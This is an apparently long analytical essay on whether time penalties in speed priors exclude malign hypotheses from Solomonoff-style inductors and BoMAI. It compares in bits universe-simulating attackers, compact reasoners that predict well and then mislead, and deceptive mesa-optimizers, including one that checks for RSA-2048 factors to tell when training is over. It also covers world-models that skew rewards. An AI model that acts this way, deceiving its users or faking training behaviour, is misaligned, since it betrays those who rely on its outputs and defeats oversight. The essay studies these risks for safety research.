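One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* doubted that a general predictor running a specialized program would ever be the shortest way to get that program's output. Another replied that the description of even a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a general predictor that learns about the world from data. The reply is convincing, but it supports only the claim that a learner will do well. The second commenter also worried that such a learner might have goals and wait to act on them, and was willing to pay perhaps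 $400 for an explanation of why the known limits on prediction error would rule this out.

Wyeth's discussion in the post suggests that an honest program could use much of the code that a compact attacker needs. A program that contains a direct definition of intelligence can use it to find the decision maker in the inductor's own world, which Wyeth thinks would be simpler than involving a second universe. The honest program and the attacker might then differ by only a few bits, which would specify what the reasoner wants.

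### Where the attacker's goal would come from

A compact reasoner is an attacker only if it has a goal that gives it reason to predict well now and mislead later. If it wants only to predict each bit accurately, it will never take a treacherous turn. Evolution produces agents with goals, but a directly written reasoner must get its goal from its code or its data.

Hubinger gives a reason to think this isn't difficult. Many short, powerful optimizers could have many simple objectives, and a large share of these optimizers would benefit from being selected, so they would perform well at first. Most of those objectives aren't what the user wants. Specifying one goal might take 20 bits, but there are about a million goals of that length, and together their programs have as much weight as a single program without those 20 bits. If one in a thousand of these goals leads to an attack, the attackers'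 combined weight is only about ten bits below that of the single program. The attackers might still disagree about what to do and when.

The reasoner also has to understand its situation. Evolved simulators can study a whole universe before they decide that an inductor may be reading their output, but a compact reasoner has only its code and the data it receives. It has to realize that someone may act on what it prints, though it doesn't have to guess an output channel, because the program prints whatever the reasoner chooses. Christiano thought this understanding would take only "a few more bits". Cohen's objection that building an unsupported belief into a program's agents makes the program longer applies here too, unless the reasoner can work out its situation from the data.

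Kosoy has suggested that a cartesian inductor might learn physics through a hypothesis that is itself an agent, whose goal is to maximize its own likelihood as a hypothesis. This goal would concern the inductor from the beginning. This agent would have to be computationally simpler than the inductor, so it would perform somewhat worse, but it could reason about the physical world without a bridge rule. Kosoy thinks such agents could be badly misaligned with the user but hasn't worked out detailed examples.

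An agent with this aim would normally predict as accurately as it could. It would have a reason to forecast falsely only if the user's response was likely to raise its later score by more than the error lowered its current one, perhaps by making the future data easier to predict. Whether this could happen depends on how much the user's decisions affect the data. No forecast can change what a camera records of a distant star, but an inductor that advises a government may change much of what it later has to predict.

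## How many bits the penalty costs each kind of hypothesis

A time penalty excludes universe-simulating hypotheses only if it outweighs their other advantages and honest hypotheses avoid most of it. Few people in the debate have tried to quantify either condition. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* complained that nobody had estimated how many short programs contain universes with simulators, or how many contain people who rely on an inductor, and asked for at least an attempt.

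### The time penalty for a whole universe

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that our universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations, such as flipping one bit, since it began. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter in the observable universe over roughly 10 billion years.

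Under Kt, a program that takes 10^120 steps has a time penalty of log 10^120 = 120 × 3.32, or about 399 bits. Fifty extra characters of program text, at 8 bits each, would lower its weight by about as much. The calculation leaves out small numerical factors, but even a tenfold error would change the penalty by only 3.3 bits.

Some speed penalties are much larger than Kt's. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano estimated that physically simulating a person for one of BoMAI's episodes would take at least 10^15 steps. Kt would penalize that by about 50 bits. BoMAI's prior multiplied a model's weight by β for every step, so with β = 0.999 the same simulation would be penalized by about 1.4 trillion bits. Christiano thought β would have to be much lower, which would make the penalty even larger.

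A penalty of that size would exclude any simulated universe that incurred it, but programs could avoid it under BoMAI's original prior, which counted only the steps a model took while running and ignored the computation needed to write the model out. Christiano pointed out that, with a few extra bits, a program could run the exact physics in advance, work out its predictions for everything that might happen in the first N episodes, and store them in a table. The finished model would then only have to look up its answers. The penalty would matter only if N were too large to specify with a trillion extra bits, which would never happen in practice.

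Cohen agreed that this was a problem. He put the chance that simulators or similar agents would dominate the original prior at perhaps one in five, and proposed penalizing the preparation too. Kt and Schmidhuber's prior already count every step from the start, so doing work during the preparation doesn't avoid the penalty under either.

### What the simulators save

Whether 399 bits is a lot depends on how large the simulators' advantage is. Xu's estimates for the universal prior are:

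- A universe that produces agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify, or 80 to 8,000 bits.
- Between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that suits the simulators, so the anthropic update saves them 20 to 30 bits.
- About one decision in 1,000 is important, so ignoring the others saves another 10 bits.

The two savings add up to at most 40 bits. If the simulators had no other advantage, and only their hypothesis had the 399-bit time penalty, that hypothesis would be about 359 bits behind.

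Xu's guess of 16 bytes for a universe is very low. Depending on the machine, the shortest programs Xu found for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes. Xu chose the 6-byte one, which a friend thought contained only about 4 bytes of information. Xu added 8 bytes for an 8-by-8 block of starting cells that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output. A reader who followed Xu's link to the 6-byte program found one that seemed to be 32 bytes. Using 32 bytes instead of 4 would add 224 bits. Xu justified choosing the shortest program by the anthropic update, but any given user may have chosen a different machine.

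Xu also argues that the description length of the simulators' universe hardly matters. The observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information, so a universe that takes 1,000 bytes to describe would be only about 0.1% of a program that matched them. One commenter objected that the simulation hypothesis competes with the true explanation of the data, which is shorter than the data themselves. Xu answered that the megabyte already measured the shortest description. If so, the program for the true explanation must also be at least a megabyte long. Most of that length would cancel out when the two programs are compared, and a difference of a few hundred bits could still determine which had more weight.

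Others think the simulators' advantage is much larger than 40 bits, because the honest hypothesis also has to locate its observation channel. Kosoy calls the advantage astronomical but gives no figure.

The universe in Lloyd's calculation has a volume of about 10^84 cubic centimetres, so picking out one cubic centimetre takes about 279 bits. Picking out one second in 10 billion years takes another 58, for a total of roughly 337. The program also needs a rule that turns the camera's hardware into a string of bits. A description such as "the first camera on a planet with oceans" may be shorter than a plain address, but then the program has to search for the place.

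In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano used 1,000 bits as an arbitrary figure for a rule that reads one particular camera. He used 600 bits for a rule that reads the most energetic events in a universe, where simulators could write their data. With those figures, the simulators would save 400 bits, which is about the time penalty for a run of 10^120 steps. They would also have to divide their effort among the predictions they wanted to influence, but Christiano expected this to take few bits, and a trillion predictions would take only 40.

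Cohen broke the simulators' side down differently and compared it with his proposed alternative, a program without agents that searches directly for important data. These were his guesses, all for the universal prior:

| What has to happen | Best guess in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output starts late enough for them to control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess the output channel correctly | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
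| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to take a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96, later 81 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct search wins by 51 bits even after the correction. Christiano objected to the 20 bits assigned to the two decisions, which imply that only one civilization in a million tries to influence an inductor. He found that surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also suggested that a program could replace the first three items with a direct search for patterns that agents had built to be found. Cohen accepted that this would save many bits. He tentatively guessed that a search for such patterns and a search for important data would differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

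A speed prior penalizes both programs, because both have to examine many possible worlds. The difference between them is so small that a time penalty on only one of them could determine which the prior favors.

### Honest hypotheses take time too

Someone gave much the same reply in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, to the commenter who thought that time and memory penalties mostly defeat the argument. These limits penalize every hypothesis, and the person who replied saw no reason to expect them to penalize universes with simulators more than others. The commenter answered that real computers have such limits, so it doesn't much matter what would happen if nobody cared about efficiency. This is a good reason to want a time penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty would separate simulators from honest programs.

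Only the ratio between the two running times affects the ranking. Suppose an honest program runs our universe for 10^120 steps and then reads the camera, while the simulators' universe takes a million times as many steps. Their time penalties are 399 and 419 bits, so the simulators lose only 20 bits, which is the low end of Xu's estimate for the anthropic update. If the simulators instead come from a small, simple universe that needs only 10^60 steps, their time penalty is 199 bits, and the speed prior gives them a 200-bit advantage.

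The reviewer who asked for numbers suggested that the simulators and the inductor's users might live in the same program's universe, since both need a universe that allows huge computations. Both hypotheses would then have the same laws and starting conditions. If the simulators' output channel started a thousand times later than the camera, the difference in running time would add only 10 bits to their penalty. Which hypothesis was favored would depend almost entirely on whether the channel or the camera was easier to specify.

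A time penalty therefore favours honest hypotheses only if some honest program can predict the camera's data without running a universe. Such a program needs a description of the camera's surroundings. Xu thinks the simplest way to specify the state of the Earth is probably to give the laws of physics, the start of the universe and the Earth's location. If so, a program that leaves out cosmic history would be longer. Leaving out a run of 10^120 steps lowers Kt only if it adds fewer than about 399 bits to the program.

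### Exact quantum physics on a classical machine

We have assumed so far that the honest program can run our universe in about as many steps as the universe itself has taken. Lloyd describes 10^120 operations as the minimum for simulating the universe on a quantum computer, but the universal machines that define these priors are classical.

Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* when he asked whether BoMAI's universal machine should be quantum too. Cohen at first recalled that a classical machine would have a quadratic slowdown, so 100 steps on a quantum computer would become 10,000. Under Kt, squaring the number of steps only doubles the time penalty, from 399 bits to 797. Dai then found three sources that gave an exponential slowdown, and Cohen accepted the correction.

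An exponential slowdown greatly increases the time penalty. A full description of the quantum state of n particles, each with two possible states, can require 2^n numbers. A simulation that updates all of them does twice as much work for each extra particle, which adds one bit to the penalty. An exact simulation of 400 such particles would have about the same time penalty as simulating the whole universe on a quantum computer. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe could store about 10^90 bits. Simulating that many two-state particles in this way would have a time penalty of about 10^90 bits.

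The Game of Life has no such difficulty, because a classical machine can update it one cell at a time. Dai worried that BoMAI's leading hypothesis might be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on a classical machine and predicts people with fast algorithms of its own invention. The penalty favors simulators from classical universes over those from universes like ours, because if the simulators' own physics is quantum, their program has the same difficulty as one that simulates our physics directly.

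BoMAI's user can adjust β, but Dai argued that this doesn't help. If β is close enough to 1 for exact quantum physics to become the leading hypothesis within a reasonable time, the extra time that aliens need is hardly penalized, and the shorter program wins. Kt has no β, and multiplying its time term by a constant wouldn't help much either. Halving it, for example, would still leave exact physics with a time penalty of 5 × 10^89 bits.

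Cohen replied that a predictor can be useful without modeling physics exactly. For any number of steps k, there is a best set of probabilities that a program can produce in k steps. An inductor limited to k steps could treat those as the true probabilities, since it can't detect any finer structure. Cohen thought the predictions should be good enough for practical purposes once k exceeded the computing power of a human brain. He added that if this reasoning failed with a safe choice of β, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous.

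Cohen is probably right that good predictions don't require exact physics, since people predict one another well without it. But his reply makes the honest hypotheses depend on approximations, and the best approximation that runs within k steps may take many bits to write down.

A user could also define the prior with a quantum machine. The time penalty for honest physics would then be at least 399 bits again, and the penalty for a universe like the Game of Life would not shrink.

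### A comparison under both speed priors

The table below compares the main kinds of hypothesis on these assumptions:

- The laws and starting conditions of our universe take 1,000 bits, and locating and reading the camera takes another 1,000, which is Christiano's arbitrary figure.
- An honest local approximation takes 10,000 bits, including a description of the camera's surroundings, and runs for 2^60 steps.
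- The simulators' universe and output channel take 128 bits, which is Xu's guess. Singling out our universe takes 1,000 bits and choosing an inductor in it takes 40, but Xu's two savings remove 40. Their universe runs for 10^120 steps.
- A compact attacker takes 400 bits for its reasoning methods and goal. It also needs 1,000 bits of information about our world, which either are in its code or count as losses while it learns them. It runs for 2^60 steps.
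- The data are a megabyte long. The table leaves out unpredictable noise, any differences in accuracy, and small overheads.

Under Kt, the total penalty is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Filan and colleagues showed that Schmidhuber's prior counts the length twice.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Log of running time | Total under Kt | Total under Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
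| Honest full physics, classical machine | 2,000 | about 10^90 | about 10^90 | about 10^90 |
| Honest full physics, quantum machine | 2,000 | 399 | 2,399 | 4,399 |
| Honest local approximation | 10,000 | 60 | 10,060 | 20,060 |
| Universe simulators | 1,128 | 399 | 1,527 | 2,655 |
| Compact attacker | 1,400 | 60 | 1,460 | 2,860 |
| Literal copy of the data | 8,000,000 | 23 | 8,000,023 | 16,000,023 |

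On a classical machine, the compact attacker comes first under Kt, 67 bits ahead of the simulators, but the simulators come first under Schmidhuber's prior, 205 bits ahead of the compact attacker. Honest full physics comes last under both, behind even the program that simply contains the data.

The time penalty makes up only 399 of the simulators' 1,527 bits under Kt, so the ranking depends mostly on lengths that nobody knows. The length of the honest approximation matters most. To rank first on a classical machine, the approximation would have to be shorter than 1,400 bits (about 175 characters of text) under Kt, or 1,298 bits (about 162 characters) under Schmidhuber's prior. If it takes 10,000 bits, the simulators rank above it under Schmidhuber's prior as long as their universe takes fewer than 2^17,804 steps.

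The ranking of the two attackers is much less stable. If the Game of Life takes 32 bytes instead of 4, the simulators' totals rise to 1,751 and 3,103 bits, and the compact attacker leads under both priors. If the compact attacker's reasoning methods and goal take more than 467 bits, the simulators lead under both. At Xu's upper limit of 1,000 bytes for a universe, the simulators' totals are 9,399 and 18,399 bits, still ahead of the 10,000-bit approximation.

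On a quantum machine, honest full physics and the simulators have the same time penalty, so it cancels and the dispute again depends on output channels. With the table's figures, honest physics beats the simulators only if locating and reading the camera takes fewer than 128 bits, and the plain address alone takes 337. But Xu allows just 16 bits for the simulators' output channel. With Christiano's figure of 600 bits, honest physics could use up to 712 bits on the camera and still beat them. After the address, this would leave 375 bits for the rule that reads the hardware, which might be enough. The compact attacker would remain ahead unless its reasoning methods were much longer than 400 bits.

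An honest learner could change the ranking more than any of these adjustments. Suppose it used the same reasoning methods as the compact attacker, learned the same 1,000 bits about our world, and aimed only to predict accurately. Its total under Kt would be close to the attacker's 1,460 bits and, like the attacker's, lower than the simulators' totals. The time penalty would barely separate the learner from the attacker, because both would run for about 2^60 steps.

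## Whether a treacherous predictor must be slower or longer than an honest one

An honest learner and a compact attacker could share almost all their code, so their penalties might be nearly equal. But the attacker also has to work out that someone relies on its predictions and decide when to mislead them. Until it does mislead them, it must predict as well as an honest program. If the treachery always took extra steps or code, every attacker would have an honest counterpart with more weight. Cohen argued for roughly this view in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, while Wei Dai and Christiano argued against it.

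### Cohen's comparison of two programs

Cohen answered Dai's worry about an alien superintelligence that predicts BoMAI's operator by comparing two programs. Program A is the algorithm the aliens use for their predictions. Program B simulates aliens who choose A, runs A, works out when to defect, and then defects. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower. Cohen concluded that a speed prior should give more weight to A, which never defects.

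Let a and b be the lengths of the two programs in bits, and let A take t_A steps. B then takes

t_B = (steps until the simulated aliens choose A) + v × t_A + (steps spent deciding whether to defect),

where v is the slowdown from running A inside the aliens' world. Since v is at least 1, t_B is greater than t_A. But Kt also counts length, so A has the lower penalty only if

log(t_B / t_A) > a − b.

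Dai replied that B may be much shorter than A. Writing out an algorithm that accurately predicts a human on a classical computer could take many bits, while specifying aliens who have a reason to invent such an algorithm could take few. This is the same gap as between N and n in Christiano's argument about approximations. If A takes 10,000 bits and B takes 1,128, B ranks ahead of A under Kt unless it is more than 2^8,872 times slower.

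BoMAI's original prior penalizes time far more heavily. With β = 0.999, each step adds about 0.0014 bits, so about six million extra steps would cancel B's advantage in length. Cohen's argument works at that setting but fails at the values of β much closer to 1 that worried Dai. If the 2^20,000 steps of exact quantum physics added only 1,000 bits, the 2^200 steps that the aliens need would add practically nothing, and the shorter program would win.

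Cohen is right that B is slower than A, but this doesn't determine which has more weight under Kt. It is also hard for a program to use the aliens' work and stay honest. A program that simulated the aliens until they chose A, then copied A out and ran it without them, might be about as short as B. But the aliens would control what the program copied, and they could give it an algorithm that defects.

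### Whether agents must run algorithms more slowly

Cohen expected the slowdown v to be large. He was 97% confident that running an algorithm on a computer inside a simulated world would take at least twice as long as running it directly, and 75% confident that simulating a universe with life in it would cause an "egregious slowdown".

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented programming language to show how a program can avoid the slowdown. The language has a command for running quoted text, so a program can compose new code and run it at full speed. Without that command, a programmer would have to write an interpreter, a program that reads code in another language and carries it out piece by piece, taking several steps for each piece.

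Christiano's proposal that an agent hand control to its own prediction code relies on a command of this kind. It makes v equal to 1. If the agent finds shortcuts, its code may run much faster than an honest simulation of physics.

The proposal depends on the reference machine (the universal machine that defines the prior), because some machines have no such command. Christiano thought a machine that defines a speed prior ought to run arbitrary programs without much slowdown, for the same reasons people want a universal machine. Dai asked why a user should want this property if BoMAI was safer without it. Christiano agreed that giving it up for safety would be fine.

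Under Kt, giving it up would achieve little. A standard result in computer science is that a universal machine with at least two work tapes can simulate t steps of any other multi-tape machine in about t × log t steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the simulated machine. For 2^60 steps, the log t factor is 60, which adds about six bits to the penalty. The constant adds more, but even a millionfold slowdown would add only 20 bits.

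### Cohen's sliding scale

Dai's other answer to the slowdown is to build the most heavily used code into the agent. No agent has to decide to do this, because the prior covers all possible agents and gives the most weight to those whose stored routines save more than they add. Christiano thought storing the innermost part of a single loop would recover almost all the lost speed.

Cohen answered by describing a range of treacherous programs. At one end is a short program with a lot of overhead, which simulates a simple universe whose inhabitants decide to predict accurately and later defect. A directly coded agent is longer but has less overhead, and an agent that already contains some of the prediction routines is longer still. At the other end, the program contains every routine it needs, so it amounts to the prediction algorithm plus a treacherous turn and is longer than the algorithm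 alone. Cohen thought he had shown that neither end was dangerous, and he asked for a specific inner loop that would make some point between them dangerous, but nobody supplied one.

But an attacker in the middle can win even if those at both ends lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- The honest algorithm A takes 10,000 bits to write out and runs for a million steps.
- A 1,400-bit agent can work out A for itself, but it runs A a thousand times more slowly.
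- One loop accounts for 99.9% of A's steps and takes 200 bits to write.
- An attacker that contains all of A needs 50 more bits for its treacherous turn.

The last column of the table uses a prior that multiplies a program's weight by 0.999 for every step. The table leaves out the time an agent spends thinking.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Total under Kt | Total with the per-step penalty |
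|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest algorithm A | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,020 | 11,443 |
| Agent with no stored routines | 1,400 | 1 billion | 1,430 | about 1,445,000 |
| Agent with the inner loop | 1,600 | 2 million | 1,621 | 4,485 |
| A plus a treacherous turn | 10,050 | 1 million | 10,070 | 11,493 |

With the per-step penalty, the attackers at both ends of the scale rank below A, as Cohen expected, but the agent that stores one loop ranks ahead of A by almost 7,000 bits. Under Kt, the agent with no stored routines has the lowest total, because its thousandfold slowdown adds only ten bits and avoiding that slowdown would add 200.

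Thinking time makes a large difference to the last column. The agent with the inner loop would lose its lead if it needed more than about 4.8 million steps to work out A, which is less than five times A's running time. A general reasoner is unlikely to discover a 10,000-bit algorithm that quickly. So a penalty this steep probably excludes the agent, but because of its thinking time rather than the overhead that Cohen emphasized. Under Kt, the agent has thousands of bits to spare for thinking.

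### Whether the extra work is wasted

Cohen's argument also assumes that an attacker's extra calculations don't help it predict. In his first proof about BoMAI, he called this the "Useless Computation Assumption". BoMAI's operator sits in a sealed room during each episode and enters rewards. A world-model is dangerous if its rewards depend on what happens outside the room afterwards, because it would give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world. Such a model has to simulate those later events. Cohen assumed that at least some of this simulation doesn't help predict the observations and rewards, so an equally accurate model without that part would be faster.

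Joe Collman, a commenter, doubted that the work is useless, because a model has to understand the operator's mind to predict the rewards, and simulating what the operator does after leaving the room might help with that. The AI researcher David Krueger raised the related point that operators imagine the consequences of their choices before they act, so a model that predicts operators closely may have to reproduce what they imagine. The model could then use this as a rough forecast of the outside world.

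Cohen accepted that some of the work could be useful, but his proof only needed some of it to be wasted. He doubted that an operator would imagine everything an accurate model of later events has to include. He wanted to derive the assumption that some work is wasted from a more basic principle, that the fastest way to simulate one possible future never involves simulating an incompatible one, but he couldn't formalize it. Collman suspected that the principle is false in general, because in a world with a fractal structure, every detail of one possible future might reappear inside another.

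Rohin Shah described a world-model that might even save time by being treacherous. BoMAI compares many possible actions before it chooses one, and an honest model has to predict the result of each. A treacherous model could report a reward of zero for any action that didn't suit its goals, without simulating that action. Observations would not reveal this as long as the model was accurate about the actions actually taken by BoMAI or the people exploring on its behalf.

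Cohen replied that his prior counts only the computation for actions that BoMAI takes, so skipping the others saves no computation. A model that selected actions by their effects outside the room would also have to simulate those effects, which adds back the extra computation. This reply depends on how the prior measures time, and a prior that counted the computation for every query would give Shah's model more weight for its shortcut. The shortcut doesn't exist for an inductor that only predicts a camera's data, since it has no alternative actions to evaluate.

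Even if none of an attacker's extra work helps it predict, that work raises its Kt only slightly. An attacker that spends as long scheming as predicting doubles its running time, which adds one bit to its Kt.

### Whether treachery needs extra code

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses an objection under the heading "Malign implies complex". The objection is that a program which predicts the first N bits correctly and then turns malign must be more complicated than one that never turns malign, so honest predictors should dominate.

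This argument works well against a hand-written switch. Such a program must contain the number N and an instruction for what to print afterwards. If N is an arbitrary number around a million, specifying it takes about 20 bits, so the honest version has about a million times as much weight. Even then, the honest program isn't shorter on every machine. On the contrived machine that Neth describes, ten zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than zeros forever.

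Xu replies that simulated agents have goals, reason about the prior, and conclude that the best plan is to predict well first and mislead later. On this view, their code contains no switch and the program doesn't specify N, the moment of the switch, because the agents choose it themselves. Cohen maintains that a program for doing science is still shorter than one for doing science and then taking a treacherous turn.

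Whether an honest predictor is shorter than a treacherous one depends on the kind of program. If the treacherous program contains an explicit instruction to start defecting, deleting that instruction makes it both shorter and honest. An agent that defects because of its goal has no such instruction to delete, so making it honest means giving it a different goal. If the attacker's goal takes 20 bits to specify, the honest program is five bits shorter if "predict every bit accurately" takes 15 bits, but ten bits longer if it takes 30. Nobody has shown which case is more typical.

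Cohen's estimate of five bits for the decision to defect is better understood as a probability than as extra code. A program that simulates a civilization doesn't need to be longer for its inhabitants to defect. Five bits means that about one suitable civilization in 32 defects. If the programs are equally long, the defectors together have about 1/32 of the civilizations' weight.

BoMAI acts on the single world-model with the most weight, so small differences in weight affect it more than they affect an inductor that averages over all hypotheses. Cohen thought this made attacks harder. Attackers who control a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight in an average might do serious damage by acting together, but a model ranked second has no influence on BoMAI. Christiano didn't see how this would help. He argued that which program ranks first depends partly on chance differences in how well programs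 compress, so picking the best one is much like drawing one at random. If agents control most of the short programs that predict well, they probably control the top-ranked one too.

Christiano's reply is convincing unless every treacherous predictor has an honest counterpart that is slightly shorter or faster. In that case, the top-ranked predictor would always be honest, however small the difference. Cohen's arguments make such counterparts plausible for predictors with an explicit switch to treachery written into their code, but not for those that turn treacherous in pursuit of a goal.

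### The case that deception is slower or longer

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from 2022, applies the same two tests to neural networks. It concerns mesa-optimizers, which are trained programs that themselves search for actions to serve some objective. The author compares an honest one with two that pursue a secret goal:

| Type | What its code has to contain | What it has to compute |
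|---|---|---|
| Honest | The intended objective | How to achieve that objective |
| Fast deceiver | The intended objective, a secret goal, and a test for whether training is over | The test, then how to achieve the current objective |
| Simple deceiver | A very simple secret goal | Why it should cooperate, what the intended objective is, and how to achieve it |

The honest program, the fast deceiver and the simple deceiver all contain the same search procedure and general knowledge. The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slower than the honest program. To tell whether it is still in training, it might check whether anyone has published the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody knew how to factor, because a training environment couldn't fake them. The simple deceiver may be shorter than the honest program, since it doesn't store the intended objective, but it takes extra time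 to work that objective out again on each run. The author concludes that a strong enough time penalty favours the honest program over both deceivers.

How strong the penalty must be depends on whether rediscovering a fact uses more resources than storing it. The author expects that it usually does, because searching for a fact means considering several wrong candidates first. In computer chess, for example, programmers have kept finding better heuristics, and older programs need exponentially more computation to match a few years of that progress.

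Kt gives much weaker support for this conclusion, because it counts only the logarithm of the extra time. Let the honest program run for t steps and be longer by m bits, and let the simple deceiver take d extra steps. Kt favours the honest program only if

log(1 + d/t) > m.

If working out the objective takes as long as everything else the program does, storing it increases the program's prior weight only if it adds less than one bit. If working it out takes a thousand times as long as everything else, the limit is about ten bits. The same limit applies to a chess heuristic that cuts computation by a factor of a thousand.

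The strongest objection to the post is that d may be close to zero. A commenter argued that a competent optimizer discovers most of what its environment rewards in the course of acting well, so a deceiver has little extra to do. The author answered that an honest program could then also work out the objective instead of storing it. The commenter replied that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that wanting something is a shorter goal to state, even in English, than wanting to find out what the environment rewards.

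The commenter later conceded that, under the post's definitions, a deceiver is always either slower or longer. The argument still fails under Kt. If the honest program runs for 2^40 steps and the deceiver's extra reasoning takes a thousand more, the difference in Kt is about a billionth of a bit. A deceiver with a goal even one bit shorter would more than offset this.

Another commenter objected that the table treats the search procedure as a neutral part that works with any goal, whereas training may produce optimizers whose goals are mixed into everything they do. The author replied that any optimizer has some minimum size, whether or not its goal can be separated from the rest, and that the argument applies at that size. This shows that optimizers need code, but not that an honest optimizer and a deceptive one need the same amount.

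The post also proposes a training method that, unlike Kt, can exclude a program for being slightly too slow. A developer trains the network under a hard limit on its thinking time, which starts very low and rises in small steps until the network performs well. A deceiver has to solve the same task as the honest program and also scheme, so the honest program should succeed at a lower limit. But each increase has to be smaller than the deceiver's extra time, and a deceiver that remembers its reasoning from earlier episodes needs hardly any extra time.

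*Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* gives a similar argument, that a sharp time penalty might leave too little time to model the intended goal alongside a secret one. It then rebuts this, drawing on Hubinger's argument that even the smallest circuits may contain learning algorithms that produce deceptive agents. But Hubinger allows in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that some speed prior might prevent deception.

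### What depends on the reference machine

If B carries out every step of A in the same way and then does more, it takes longer than A on any machine. This is the only part of Cohen's argument that holds for every reference machine, and it doesn't determine which program has more weight.

Treacherous predictors also exist on every universal machine. For any honest program and any number N, there is another program that gives the same output for N bits and then prints something false. It is longer than the honest program by at most the number of bits needed to specify N, plus a constant, and counting the output bits slows it down only a little. The constant depends on the machine and may be large, but no choice of machine removes such programs from the prior.

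No general claim that treachery makes a program longer holds on every machine. Switching machines can change the difference in length between two programs by as much as the length of an interpreter, which may be hundreds or thousands of bits. The extra lengths in dispute here, such as five bits for a decision or ten for a goal, are much smaller. Christiano's claim that agents can run new code with no slowdown also holds only on some machines, although on others the slowdown usually adds just a few bits to Kt.

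Cohen's early proof therefore needed an assumption about the machine. One commenter named it "no grue", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Roughly, the assumption requires a machine on which natural descriptions are short and artificial switches like Goodman's are long. The commenter suspected that no such machine exists. Cohen answered by describing one, a universal machine that translates each program into an English description and then runs whatever the description specifies.

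That machine would probably require longer descriptions for arbitrary switches, since "green" is shorter than "green until 2030, then blue". It would penalize attackers with goals less, because very few English words are needed to describe a simple universe, or an agent that wants a lot of paperclips, and the treachery would follow without being mentioned in the description.

Cohen's 2020 version of the work uses a different prior and replaces the "no grue" and useless-computation assumptions with a "Space Requirements Assumption" about how much memory dangerous world-models need compared with harmless ones. Cohen tested this assumption with experiments, which can support it for particular machines and tasks but can't establish it for every reference machine.

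## Whether a penalty can exclude attackers and still allow learning

Even if every attacker were somewhat slower than its honest counterpart, the difference in Kt would usually be tiny. A steeper penalty would make the difference larger, but honest hypotheses need computation time too, so a penalty steep enough to exclude every attacker might also exclude everything the inductor could learn from.

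### Penalties steeper than a logarithm

The table below applies four time penalties to hypotheses from the earlier comparison. The honest local approximation takes 10,000 bits and 2^60 steps, the universe simulators take 1,128 bits and 2^399 steps, and the compact attacker takes 1,400 bits and 2^60 steps. The last column is for a program that contains a megabyte of data and copies it out. The totals are in bits and include program length.

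| Penalty for T steps | Honest approximation | Universe simulators | Compact attacker | Literal copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log T (Kt) | 10,060 | 1,527 | 1,460 | 8,000,023 |
| 10 × log T | 10,600 | 5,118 | 2,000 | 8,000,230 |
| 1 bit per 2^60 steps | 10,001 | about 2^339 | 1,401 | 8,000,000 |
| 1 bit per step | about 2^60 | about 2^399 | about 2^60 | 16,000,000 |

The last row is the proposal to multiply a program's weight by 2^(−T), here combined with the usual weight for length. It certainly excludes simulated universes, but the literal copy now comes first. To copy n bits, a program has to contain them, along with a short copying instruction of c bits. If the machine copies one bit per step, the program runs for about n steps. Its total penalty is therefore

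n + c + n = 2n + c.

Any program that runs for more than 2n + c steps has a larger penalty than the literal copy from its running time alone, however short the program is. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so a program with a smaller penalty than the copy must average between one and about two steps per bit. That is enough to print a run of zeros, but not to recognize a face or simulate a falling ball.

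Programs that store the data verbatim are useless for prediction. For every such program that continues the data so far with a 0, another of the same length and speed continues it with a 1. An inductor dominated by these programs therefore gives each possible next bit a probability of about one half.

A lower rate allows more computation. If each step adds r bits, the literal copy beats any program that runs for more than about n × (1 + 1/r) steps. Multiplying the weight by 0.999 for each step makes r about 0.0014, which allows roughly 700 steps per bit of data. The far lower rate in the third row of the table excludes the simulators completely and adds only one bit to the honest approximation. So a linear penalty can exclude simulated universes and still allow learning if someone knows roughly how much computation honest prediction needs and sets the rate accordingly. A linear penalty does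 not help against a compact attacker that is as fast as the honest program.

### How accuracy makes up for a slow start

A hypothesis's current weight depends on its initial penalty plus its total loss on the data so far. If a hypothesis starts 400 bits behind a rival because of a long set-up, it overtakes the rival once its total loss is more than 400 bits lower.

Suppose universe simulators start 400 bits behind an honest approximation but predict 0.01 bits better per observation. This advantage is small, about what a forecaster gains by giving the true outcome a probability of 50.35% instead of 50%.

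- After 40,000 observations, the two hypotheses have equal weight. At one observation per second, this takes about 11 hours.
- After another 3,000 observations, the simulators are 30 bits ahead, so they have about a billion times as much weight.

Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by ten would only delay the crossover to about 400,000 observations, or less than five days. The simulators' running time grows as they keep predicting, but this hardly affects its logarithm, because they took almost all their steps before the first observation.

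The simulators can catch up only if the honest hypothesis is imperfect. If an honest hypothesis assigns exactly the true probabilities, no rival can predict better on average, and a rival that starts 400 bits behind has at most a 2^(−400) chance of ever catching up. A slow but accurate honest program can also overtake simulators who rely on approximations, if there is enough data to make up for its initial penalty.

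The initial penalty therefore limits how long an inductor can safely use a rough model. To remove that limit, the penalty would have to keep growing for the attackers but not for the honest hypothesis. A one-time penalty for set-up cannot do this, however large it is, although a penalty of 2^339 bits would protect the inductor for far longer than anyone could collect data.

### The penalty in Cohen's 2019 agent

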